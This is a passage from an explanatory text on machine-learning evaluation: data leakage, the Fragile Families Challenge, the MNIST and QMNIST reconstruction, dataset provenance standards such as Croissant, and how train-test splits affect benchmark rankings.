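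| Selecting features on training and test data together | Picking the genes that best track a disease in all patients | Yes, on the same condition |
| Duplicates | The same X-ray in both sets | Only if the curators remove them |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs for it | No |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later years and testing on earlier ones | Only if the curators split by date |
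| Dependence between the sets | Images of one patient in both sets | Only if the curators split by patient |
| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism | No |

Publishing a split does not stop researchers from mixing training and test data. Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set but filled in its missing values together with those in the training data. Organisers can prevent the worst of this leakage by keeping the test outcomes secret, so that researchers cannot use them to fill in missing values.

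An error in the shared files affects everyone who uses the standard split. If the official data include a column for the blood-pressure drugs, every team's model can use it and every score will be too high. A random split of data covering several decades has a similar effect, because every model can train on years later than those it must predict. Wang's analysis also had this problem. When Kapoor and Narayanan tested only on later years, Wang's best complex model scored 0.77 and the best logistic regression 0.80. Researchers have found errors of this kind in published benchmarks for document classification and drug discovery.

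Counting sampling bias as leakage stretches the term, since the model receives no information it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count it, but they include it because, like other forms of leakage, it produces spurious correlations and inflated scores.

The same published split can be sound in one paper and leaky in another, depending on what the researchers claim. Suppose a hospital's dataset has several scans from each patient, and some patients appear in both the training and test sets. The split leaks if the researchers claim that their model works on new patients, but it may be sound if they claim only that the model works on future scans of existing patients.

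### How many papers leakage affects

Kapoor and Narayanan also gathered reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields. In their 2023 paper, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, and Roth still cited that figure in May 2026. The rates differ widely. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions and other legal matters, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers.

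The total is probably too low, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls it "a vast underestimate". Errors can go unnoticed for years even in prominent papers. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* gathered over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage. But reviewers may be more likely to examine fields where they already suspect trouble, so the rates they report are a poor guide to machine-learning research as a whole. An affected paper's conclusion may also be true despite its faulty evidence.

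Seven of the 22 reviews behind the 2023 count describe problems in fields that had standard datasets. These fields often had no fixed train-test split or metric, so researchers using the same data still ran their own tests.

### Model info sheets

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions that researchers fill in and attach to a paper. The answers have to support three claims: that the test data played no part in training or preprocessing, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the paper is about. A researcher who uses blood-pressure drugs as a feature to predict high blood pressure would have to explain why a doctor would know about those drugs before making the diagnosis. A fixed split cannot check whether a feature is legitimate, because it determines only which rows are used for training and testing, not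 which columns. It also cannot reveal that a paper makes a claim about all hospitals after testing on one.

Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheets would have detected the leakage in all four civil war papers. This is weak evidence, since they already knew the errors. Colaresi and Mahmood might have had trouble explaining how someone else had filled the gaps in their file, although having to ask might have sent them back to the original data. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that authors can fill in a sheet wrongly, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that authors and reviewers who know little about machine learning may miss subtle leaks.

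They also advise fields to adopt a common task where possible, with an impartial third party scoring models on a secret test set, an approach sociologists had already tried.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of American families, deliberately including many with unmarried parents, since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers interviewed the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017 they had collected the age-15 data but not yet released them, so predictions could be tested against outcomes that were still hidden. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this test.

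The organisers chose six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the main caregiver took part in job training. Participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, plus the six outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half. The organisers used some of those families for a public leaderboard during the contest and kept the rest, the holdout set, for a single scoring at the end. Valid entries came from 160 teams, which had to submit their code as well as their predictions.

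The score compares a team's squared errors with those of a crude guess, the average outcome in the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of the team's squared errors) / (sum of the crude guess's squared errors)

Predictions score 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than the crude guess. The best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and about 0.05 or less for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means that the root mean squared error is only about 11% smaller than that of the crude guess.

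Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a regression on just four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many were worse.

The low scores are hard to blame on any one team, because 160 teams used a wide range of methods and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. Some families were hard for every team to predict. High scores would also have been credible, because no team could choose which families it was tested on or adjust its model after seeing its holdout score. The contest also prevented the leak that had undermined the civil war papers. According to *REFORMS*, 73% of the possible entries in the data were missing, mostly because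 the questionnaires skipped questions that did not apply. Teams had no access to the holdout outcomes, so they could not use them to fill these gaps.

The contest was less reliable for identifying the best entry. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that when the organisers repeatedly resampled the holdout families, the top-ranked entry for grades changed more than half the time. Choosing the best of 160 entries by their holdout scores also makes the winning score too high, though Salganik and colleagues think the excess is small.

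### Why low scores do not prove that lives are unpredictable

All 160 teams had the same variables and the same training families, so a weakness in either would have held them all back. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

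Here Y is the outcome, X is everything recorded about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people. Irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of variables, so recording new ones may lower it. More training cases lower learning error.

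Irreducible error and learning error were probably both large in the Challenge. Teams had grades for only 2,121 training children and about six times as many variables. A researcher who cut these variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairwise interactions would still have 500,500 weights to estimate. Adding variables might reduce irreducible error but increase learning error, because there would be more to learn from the same number of families.

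To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study, deliberately choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best model predicted. One girl's father had died after the age-9 interviews, and her mother had become depressed. A boy who normally did well at his online school spent the term in question working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.15. No survey at age 9 could have recorded these events. A survey could in principle have recorded other causes, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school each morning. However, explanations found after the fact can seem more convincing than they should. The interviews also did not yield a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

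Other data have given higher scores for some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports an R² of 0.38 for a model that used essays, teachers' assessments and genetic data to predict how much education people had by age 33. A model resembling the Challenge's simple baseline scored 0.18 on the same outcome. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their 40s that reached 0.53 for hourly wages. But the best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* scored only 0.013 for individual lifespans.

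The Challenge therefore cannot establish a limit on how predictable lives are in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept the narrower conclusion that predictions of individual life outcomes from the data usually available are likely to be poor, especially for young and marginalised people.

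## MNIST: lost records of origin and a rebuilt test set

MNIST is a benchmark of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It was the larger and sharper collection that Munson, Duda and Hart had asked for. Hundreds of papers report scores on its test set, but nobody kept a full account of how the images were processed or a list of who wrote each digit. Another 50,000 test images were lost.

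### Making MNIST from NIST's digits

The digits come from a handwriting collection that NIST released in the early 1990s. Each writer filled in a form with spaces for 130 digits, 13 of each, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025). NIST took its training digits from 2,000 employees of the US Census Bureau and its test digits from 500 high-school students, whose writing was considerably harder to read. A program trained on one group and tested on the other therefore faced a distribution shift.

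Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so in 1994 they mixed the two groups. A paper from that year gives the recipe in two paragraphs:

1. Sort the students' digits by writer. Put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, nearly 30,000 in each.
2. Fill each set up to 60,000 with employees' digits, starting from the first digit in NIST's file for the training set and from number 35,000 for the test set.
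3. Scale each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, using shades of grey to smooth the edges.
4. Place it in an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with its centre of gravity (the average position of the ink) in the middle.

No writer appeared in both the training and test sets, as in Bledsoe's split of Highleyman's characters. The creators then cut the test set from 60,000 images to 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time were slow.

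Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to follow this recipe. Although Bottou had helped write it, they had to guess how most of the image processing was done. The recipe does not specify how to crop NIST's 128-by-128-pixel black-and-white originals, how to fit a rectangular crop into a square, how to turn black and white into grey, how to round the centre of gravity to a whole pixel, or which stray specks to ignore. It also gives the number of students' digits as 58,527, when there are 58,646. Even its fairly precise instructions for choosing digits produced a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few.

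### Matching the images

Yadav and Bottou started from an unusual resizing routine that survived in the code of Lush, an old programming system. Their first version behaved much like MNIST in experiments, but they could not match its images to the originals because many handwritten digits look alike. The grey pixels along the stroke edges were more distinctive. After finding that the lightest zero in their set corresponded to the lightest zero in MNIST, they adjusted the resizing and centring until the grey pixels matched.

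After that they could automate the matching. They measured the distance between two images by the differences between their pixels, allowing for small shifts, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing of the two training sets. They looked at the worst pairs, worked out what MNIST's creators might have done differently, changed the program and ran the matching again. They tuned the program on training images only, which left the 10,000 known test images as an independent check.

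In the final version, called QMNIST, 59,853 of the 60,000 training images line up with their originals, and the other 147 are off by one pixel. After correcting for these shifts, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's creators had found and removed. MNIST still has too many pixels with the value 128, and Yadav and Bottou could not think of a simple procedure that would produce them.

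Each digit could now be traced to its writer. The official test set has 5,001 digits by high school students and 4,999 by employees, but only 48 employees wrote that second half. The employees' digits are clean enough to add little to the error rate, so an MNIST score mostly reflects how well a program reads the students' handwriting. In the training set, long runs of digits by the same employee alternate with students' digits. Programs usually train on small batches of consecutive images, so half of a batch may come from one person unless the researcher shuffles the images first.

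The reconstruction also exposed a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel away from the centre of its image. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set. A researcher who followed the published description would therefore have got a worse score than the original authors, and might well have blamed the method.

### Testing on the lost digits

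The same program could rebuild the 50,000 test images that the creators had never distributed, so no researcher could have tuned a model on them. Yadav and Bottou trained a range of models on MNIST and tested them on both the original test set and the rebuilt images. The models included LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits; VGG-11 and ResNet-18, which are more recent designs; and two models from an online MNIST challenge.

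| Model | Error on the official test set | Error on the lost digits | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (copies the commonest label among the 3 most similar training digits) | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| Single network from the challenge | 0.86% | 0.97% | 0.11 |
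| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Three networks combined, from the challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

Reconstruction errors cannot explain the differences, because LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.81% on the rebuilt versions of the official test images, almost the same as on the originals. Yadav and Bottou conclude that adaptive overfitting is real but far milder than people had feared. Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion with newly collected test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though they could not rule out that their new images were harder than the old ones.

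The MNIST test controls for difficulty better, but not perfectly. LeNet-5's gap is about 2.6 standard errors if the digits are independent, but digits written by the same person are not independent. The lost digits also include writing by more than 200 employees not represented in the official test set. If the 48 employees in the official set write neatly, every model's official score would be slightly too good. The nearest-neighbour method made far more errors to begin with, but it has little to tune and its gap is still about as large as LeNet-5's. Some of the difference may therefore come from easier digits in the official test set rather than from reuse of that set.

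The best settings were largely the same on the official test set and the lost digits. They were identical for nearest neighbours and the support vector machine. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size changed from 700 units on the official test set to 1,100 on the lost digits, but a statistical test on the official digits found no significant difference between any sizes from 300 to 1,100.

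The ranking of the models also barely changed. In the table, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 change places, as do LeNet-5 and the single network from the challenge. Each pair had differed by only about four misclassified digits on the official test.

### Why rankings outlast scores

Yadav and Bottou argue that model rankings remain stable because all the models are evaluated on the same test set. In their example, classifier A misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and classifier B misclassifies 170.

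| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 9,790 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 40 | 160 |

The 9,950 digits on which both are right or both are wrong cannot show which is better. Of the other 50, B wins 40 and A wins 10. If the two were equally good, each of these 50 digits would be like the toss of a coin, and B's lead would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. B's actual lead is

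(40 − 10) / √50 ≈ 4.24 standard deviations.

The probability of so large a lead by luck is about 0.000011. The Bonferroni correction allows for repeated comparisons by dividing the permitted error probability, usually 0.05, by the number of comparisons K. B's lead remains significant as long as 0.05/K is at least 0.000011, so K can be as high as 4,545. (That figure, which Yadav and Bottou give, depends on rounding the probability. Without rounding, the limit is about 4,526.)

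An error rate on its own is much more fragile. A's error rate is 2%, with a standard error of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.14 percentage points.

For a single experiment, the 95% confidence interval for A's error rate is 2% plus or minus 0.27 points, which only just excludes B's 1.7%. For 50 experiments, the same correction widens the interval to about 1.5% to 2.5%, which easily includes B's error rate. After many experiments, the same data can therefore still show that B is better than A, even though they no longer give a precise estimate of either error rate.

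This advantage depends on the classifiers making mostly the same mistakes. Suppose A and B still made 200 and 170 errors but had only 70 in common. They would then disagree on 230 digits, 130 in B's favour and 100 in A's. B would still lead by 30 digits, but that lead would be only 2 standard deviations and would survive just two comparisons. Two versions of one method usually share most of their errors, but very different methods may not.

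The correction also assumes that researchers list all their comparisons before seeing any scores. In practice they look at one score and then design the next model. Yadav and Bottou acknowledge that accounting for this requires much more complex mathematics, but argue that the correction keeps the same form.

### What a record of origin should contain

Most of this detective work would have been unnecessary if the creators had published good provenance metadata with the images. A useful record has at least these fields:

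| Field | What it lets another researcher check |
|---|---|
| Source | Which population supplied the examples |
| Collection date | Whether any training example is later than the test examples |
| Person or group identifiers | Whether one writer, patient or school is in both sets |
| Processing code | How the raw files became the published ones |
| Label source | Who or what assigned the labels, and on what basis |
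| Version | Whether two papers used the same edition of the data |
| Checksum | Whether a downloaded file is identical to the published one |
| Split membership | Which set each example belongs to |

A checksum is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel almost certainly changes the string.

*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how poor documentation spoiled many results on a popular liver disorders dataset. The task is to use blood tests to predict how much alcohol people drink. The dataset's last column marks each row as training or test data, but the documentation did not make this clear. Many highly cited papers mistakenly used that column as the value to predict, so their models were learning to predict which set a patient belonged to.

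Differences between versions of a dataset also make results hard to compare. Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, circulated for years in several versions with different values, so published scores on it are not necessarily comparable. The documentation for a German credit-risk dataset mixed up the codes for eight variables, including whether a borrower owned or rented a home. A statistician traced the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty version from 1994 has been widely used.

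### Datasheets, OpenML and Croissant

In 2021 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Their datasheet has 57 questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected it and who maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of them, such as whether the data contain errors or redundancies and whether they identify groups by gender or race. Data cards, which researchers proposed in 2022, serve a similar purpose. Both are written for people, and a program cannot easily use them to load the right file or check a split.

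The repository OpenML stores part of the record in a form that programs can use. Its basic unit is a task, which combines a dataset, the column to predict and a train-test split. A researcher's program downloads the task, runs on the given split and can upload its predictions for others to reuse. Because the task specifies both the target and the split, nobody should mistake one for the other, as the users of the liver data did. OpenML's *Benchmarking* also describes a curated suite of tasks, CC18, whose makers left out any dataset without a known source because they reasoned that nobody could investigate an odd result on such data.

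An OpenML task still leaves the validation procedure and much of the preprocessing to the user. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* found that many researchers choose a model's settings using a single validation set. Rotating through five validation sets gave better models on almost every dataset and changed some comparisons between methods. The paper suggests that OpenML should add a default validation procedure to each task.

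MLCommons maintains Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset records. The current version, 1.1, dates from January 2026. The table shows part of what a Croissant record for MNIST might contain. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) defines which entries are compulsory.

| Property | Possible entry for MNIST | Status |
|---|---|---|
| name | MNIST | required |
| creator | LeCun, Cortes and Burges | required |
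| datePublished | 1998 | required |
| license | The terms of use | required |
| distribution | The files of images and labels | required |
| version | 1.0.0 | recommended |
| sha256 | A checksum for each file | optional |
| prov:wasDerivedFrom | NIST's handwriting collection | optional |
| prov:wasGeneratedBy | The program run that cropped, scaled and centred the digits | optional |
| a field linked to cr:Split | "Training" or "test" for each image | optional |
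| a field of type cr:Label | The digit, from 0 to 9 | optional |
| a field for the writer | A number for each writer | optional |

A record could therefore be valid without containing any of the information that Yadav and Bottou had to recover. The two entries that begin with "prov" use an existing web standard for describing where data came from. MLCommons (2026) presents this kind of provenance as a main feature of version 1.1, because it lets a program trace a file or a single example back through each processing step.

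### Who fills in the records, and who reads them

By February 2026, MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant records, and the large repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all supported the format. However, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CroissantMiner* that repositories generate records automatically from the data files, which show the names and types of the columns but not who collected the data or how. Automatic records also usually require uploading the data to a public platform, which is impossible for many medical datasets. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates the records on the data owner's computer.

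This information is often missing from the accompanying papers too. Arda and colleagues had people check 102 papers introducing datasets, most of them popular, for the information in each of Croissant's fields. Almost all the papers explained how the data were collected and cleaned, but only 51% had a plan for versions or maintenance, 26% gave the collection period and 24% named a licence. Some of the missing information may be on the datasets' web pages. But *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), which examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four repositories, found instructions for use more often than any other kind of information.

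Arda and colleagues also tested 24 AI systems at extracting the fields from papers. The best scored 0.71 out of 1, so they recommend that authors review its drafts. Newer models may do better, but they cannot extract a collection date that isn't in the paper.

Conferences can make authors supply the information. In 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required Croissant records in its datasets and benchmarks track. NeurIPS reported that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information and 4.9% lacked a description. Few authors used an optional extension for describing collection practices and biases. The track's organisers made a minimal version of that extension compulsory for 2026 and said that reviewers would see a flag on submissions without it (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026).

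Less is known about whether anybody reads the records. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 69% of reviewers found the automatic metadata reports useful, while 11% admitted judging datasets from the paper alone. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered, and they were probably more conscientious than the rest.

In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 15 papers that used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online messages that exists in three versions of different sizes. Seven papers did not specify a version, and none examined in depth whether the data suited their purpose. The sample is small and came from the top results of a Google Scholar search, so it shows that these omissions occur in prominent papers but not how common they are.

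### What a record can prove

Even a complete record would contain only claims by the dataset's makers, though some are easy to test. *Source code for torchvision.datasets.mnist*, from the widely used PyTorch library, includes a checksum for each MNIST file, so a program can detect a damaged or altered copy. An exact copy passes this check even though it contains the half-pixel error. Writer identifiers let anyone confirm that no writer is in both the training and test sets, provided the identifiers are right.

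Software can also check a record's form. NeurIPS gives authors an online tool that checks whether a Croissant file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether the data will load. It cannot verify that the stated source is true. Even people who know the format well make mistakes. The SHA-256 checksums in the main example of MLCommons' own specification are 32 characters long instead of 64, so they could not match any file.

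Testing the other claims requires the raw data. MNIST's published description gave the wrong number of digits written by students, and every later paper could have repeated the error. Yadav and Bottou caught it because NIST's original images still existed and could be counted.

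## The Penn Treebank: one standard split and the ranking of close systems

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word of a text with its grammatical category, such as singular noun or past participle. Researchers usually train and test English taggers on *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-checked labels. Since a 2002 paper by Michael Collins, the custom has been to train on sections 00 to 18, tune on sections 19 to 21 (the development set) and test on sections 22 to 24. The test set has 5,462 sentences and 129,654 tokens (words and punctuation marks). A good tagger already labelled more than 96% of these tokens correctly in 2000, so most later improvements were fractions of a percentage point.

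### Six taggers on twenty new splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked whether the ranking of these taggers depended on the split. They chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each claimed to be the best of its time. Three failed to compile or crashed. The other six reproduced their published scores closely, two of them exactly, and ranked in the published order.

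On the standard split, every difference between two taggers was statistically significant under McNemar's test. This test is a paired comparison, like the one that kept MNIST rankings stable.

Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits of the same sentences, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. They retrained all six taggers on each split and repeated the significance tests, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. They did the same with OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels from a single experienced annotator. The last two columns of the table show the number of splits, out of 20, on which each tagger was significantly better than the one above it.

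| Tagger | Published accuracy | Replicated accuracy | Lead over the tagger above (points) | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TnT (2000) | 96.46% | 96.46% | – | – | – |
| Collins (2002) | 97.11% | 97.14% | 0.68 | 20 | 20 |
| LAPOS (2011) | 97.22% | 97.22% | 0.08 | 20 | 7 |
| Stanford (2011) | 97.32% | 97.35% | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| NLP4J (2016) | 97.64% | 97.42% | 0.07 | 19 | 20 |
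| Flair (2018) | 97.85% | 97.74% | 0.32 | 20 | 20 |

Four of the five leads between adjacent systems in the published ranking held on nearly every random split of the Penn Treebank, and three of the five did on OntoNotes. The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was almost never significant. The size of a lead on the standard split poorly predicted whether it would hold on random splits. On the Penn Treebank, leads of 0.07 and 0.08 points held, but the lead of 0.13 points did not.

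Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford tagger is "overfit to the standard split". That seems too strong for the Penn Treebank, where the tagger scored lower than LAPOS on only two of the 20 random splits. The correction also made the test on each random split harder to pass than the single test on the standard split. The Stanford tagger is probably slightly better than LAPOS on this text. The OntoNotes results are stronger evidence against the tagger, because there it scored lower than LAPOS on 14 splits.

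### Why an exact repeat can still mislead

TnT scored 96.46% in 2000 and 96.46% again in 2019. This shows that the program and the data survived intact, but the second test used the same articles as the first, so any luck in the choice of articles came back too. The lead of one system over another on a benchmark has three parts:

observed lead = true lead + luck of the split + luck of the run

The true lead is the average lead over many training and test samples from the same source. Suppose tagger B is on average 0.05 points worse than tagger A, but sections 22 to 24 happen to shift the comparison 0.18 points towards B. B then leads by 0.13 points on the standard split. If both programs are deterministic, every team that repeats the comparison on that split will find the same lead, even though A will score higher on most other splits.

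A test set with more headlines could reorder taggers that are otherwise close. Gorman and Bedrick found that the six taggers disagreed most on headline-like sentences, because several of them treat a capital letter as a sign of a proper name. In "Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers", five of the six labelled "Chicken" as a proper name.

A significance test on the standard split gives only partial protection. McNemar's test allows for luck in the test sample, but it treats tokens as independent, although tokens from the same article are not. For example, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article. The test also treats the two trained taggers as fixed, so it cannot show whether a different training sample would have reversed their order.

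### Four sources of variation

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to variation in benchmark results. They used two image tasks, two language tasks and one task of predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied each source 200 times while keeping everything else fixed. For tuning, they instead ran 20 independent searches with each of three common search methods.

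- **Test sample and training sample.** Drawing new training and test examples caused the most variation. For the three classification tasks, its size was close to the standard error expected from the number of test examples. The limited size of the test set therefore explains most of it, and differences between training samples add less.
- **Random initialisation.** The random numbers from which training starts generally caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data. The order in which the program went through the training examples mattered about as much as initialisation.
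- **Tuning.** Repeating the search for good settings caused about as much variance as initialisation, on average.

The total variation was about as large as the improvements that papers typically report on these tasks. Many deep-learning papers average several runs from different starting points, which reduces one of the smaller sources of variation but not the largest. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging even 100 such runs was at best about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the data and the tuning.

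Varying everything, with fresh tuning for each of 100 runs, took 1,070 hours, while tuning once and varying the rest took 21 hours. The faster method was equivalent to between 2 and 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding whether method A is better than method B. Across paired runs on different splits, A should win more often than chance would explain, and often enough to matter, for which they suggest a threshold of 75%. By that rule, the Stanford tagger beats LAPOS on the Penn Treebank, where it won on 18 of 20 random splits, but not on OntoNotes, where it won on 6. Gorman and Bedrick use a stricter count that includes only splits with a significant lead, and a small but real improvement often won't produce a significant lead within a single split.

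### Graph neural networks

Changing the split can matter much more when training data are scarcer than in the Penn Treebank, which has over 900,000 training tokens. Graph neural networks classify items using both the items' features and the links between them. A common test is to predict the topics of scientific papers from their words and citations. By 2018, researchers had tested a number of these models on only one split of three citation datasets, the Planetoid split, which provides 20 labelled papers per topic for training.

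Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, trained four well-known designs with the same procedure and tuning effort. They compared the Planetoid split with another random split of the same size, then averaged the results over 100 random splits with 20 initialisations each. The table gives accuracies for two of the datasets.

| Model | CORA: Planetoid | CORA: another split | CORA: mean of 100 | PubMed: Planetoid | PubMed: another split | PubMed: mean of 100 |
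|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9% | **79.0%** | 81.5% | **79.0%** | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| GAT | **82.8%** | 77.9% | **81.8%** | 77.0% | 69.5% | **78.7%** |
| MoNet | 82.2% | 77.9% | 81.3% | 77.7% | **70.7%** | 78.6% |
| GraphSAGE (max-pooling version) | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.3% | 76.1% |

On PubMed, GCN ranked first with the Planetoid split and tied for last with the other split. Changing the split lowered every model's PubMed score by 6 to 10 points, several times the gaps between models. Over 100 splits, GCN, GAT and MoNet finished within a point of one another on both datasets, and their scores varied by more than that from run to run, so there is no good reason to rank these three. The results do support larger differences, such as the gap between these models and logistic regression, which ignores the citations and averaged only 57.1% on CORA.

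Some results from the Planetoid split were robust. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) describes experiments with corrupted graphs that its authors repeated on random splits because of this criticism. All the methods scored slightly lower, but the main conclusions held.

Giving up the standard split has its own drawback, because if every group draws its own random splits, researchers regain a choice that the benchmark had removed. *Graph as a feature* (2024) argues that papers on graph networks still differ in the size of their splits, the choice of training nodes and the settings, so readers cannot easily tell whether a better result comes from the model or from the experimental setup.

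### Repeating runs and repeating splits

Eve and colleagues measured how much precision researchers gain from repeating an experiment on one split and how much from changing the split. They drew small study sets, of a size typical for benchmarks, from simulated data, pathology images and Yelp reviews. They reserved at least 100,000 other examples, enough to measure each trained model's true performance almost exactly. The evaluation error is the difference between a model's test score and its true performance. They expressed the benefit of repetition as a gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would need to be to give an equally precise score.

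For K training runs on one fixed split, the gain is approximately

gain = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the evaluation errors of two runs on that split. It is also a share of the noise. Some of the error comes from which examples are in the test set and affects every run alike, and the rest comes from which of those examples a particular run gets wrong. If the variances of these two parts are A₁ and A₂, then ρ = A₁/(A₁ + A₂). Averaging more runs shrinks A₂ but has no effect on A₁.

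One of the methods, a regression on randomly generated features, had ρ of about 0.35 when trained on 100 examples. For 20 runs the formula gives

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.35) = 20 / 7.65 ≈ 2.6

and the measured gain was 2.3. However many runs a researcher averages, the gain cannot exceed 1/0.35, or about 2.9. When Eve and colleagues spent the same 20 runs on 20 different splits, the gain was 9.3. Ridge regression, which gives the same model every time it is run on the same data, has ρ = 1. Repeating it on one split therefore gains nothing, but 20 different splits gave a gain of 3.9.

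Researchers often stop at five splits, when each example has been in the test set once. With 1,000 simulated training examples, precision kept improving well beyond five. After 200 splits, the gain ranged from about 5 for ridge regression to 15 for the random-features method.

More splits do not always settle which method is better. On the Yelp reviews, the language model BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, yet XLM-RoBERTa won on roughly 70% to 85% of single splits. Its average was lower because it occasionally failed to learn at all. Averages over 20 splits put the two models in the right order in 56% of trials, compared with 24% for one split. Shchur and colleagues saw the same pattern in GAT, which on one dataset scored below 40% in 138 of 2,000 runs and was otherwise about as good as its rivals. A researcher who can retrain after a failure may reasonably prefer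 the method that usually wins, even if its average is lower.

### New text is harder than a random split

Random splits of the Penn Treebank all draw on the same newspaper. Gorman and Bedrick noticed that taggers scored slightly higher on them than on the standard split, probably because sentences from one article could end up in both the training and test sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also overestimate how well taggers will work in practice, because people use them on text from other sources and later dates, where the language differs.

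They compared several ways of splitting the data on seven language tasks. One put the longest sentences in the test set. Another, the adversarial split, was chosen to make the test set as unlike the training set as possible. They then tested the models on new samples of similar text, such as stories from another news organisation, the next day's tweets or a later year's headlines. The table shows four of the tasks. Each figure is the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids.

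| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Classifying news headlines | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emoji in tweets | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new text for all seven tasks, and even adversarial splits did so for four. Rankings also differed between random splits and new text. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the part of their tagger that chooses the tags of a sentence jointly, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose significantly on the new sample, from 0.927 to 0.930. Drawing more random splits would not have revealed this improvement.

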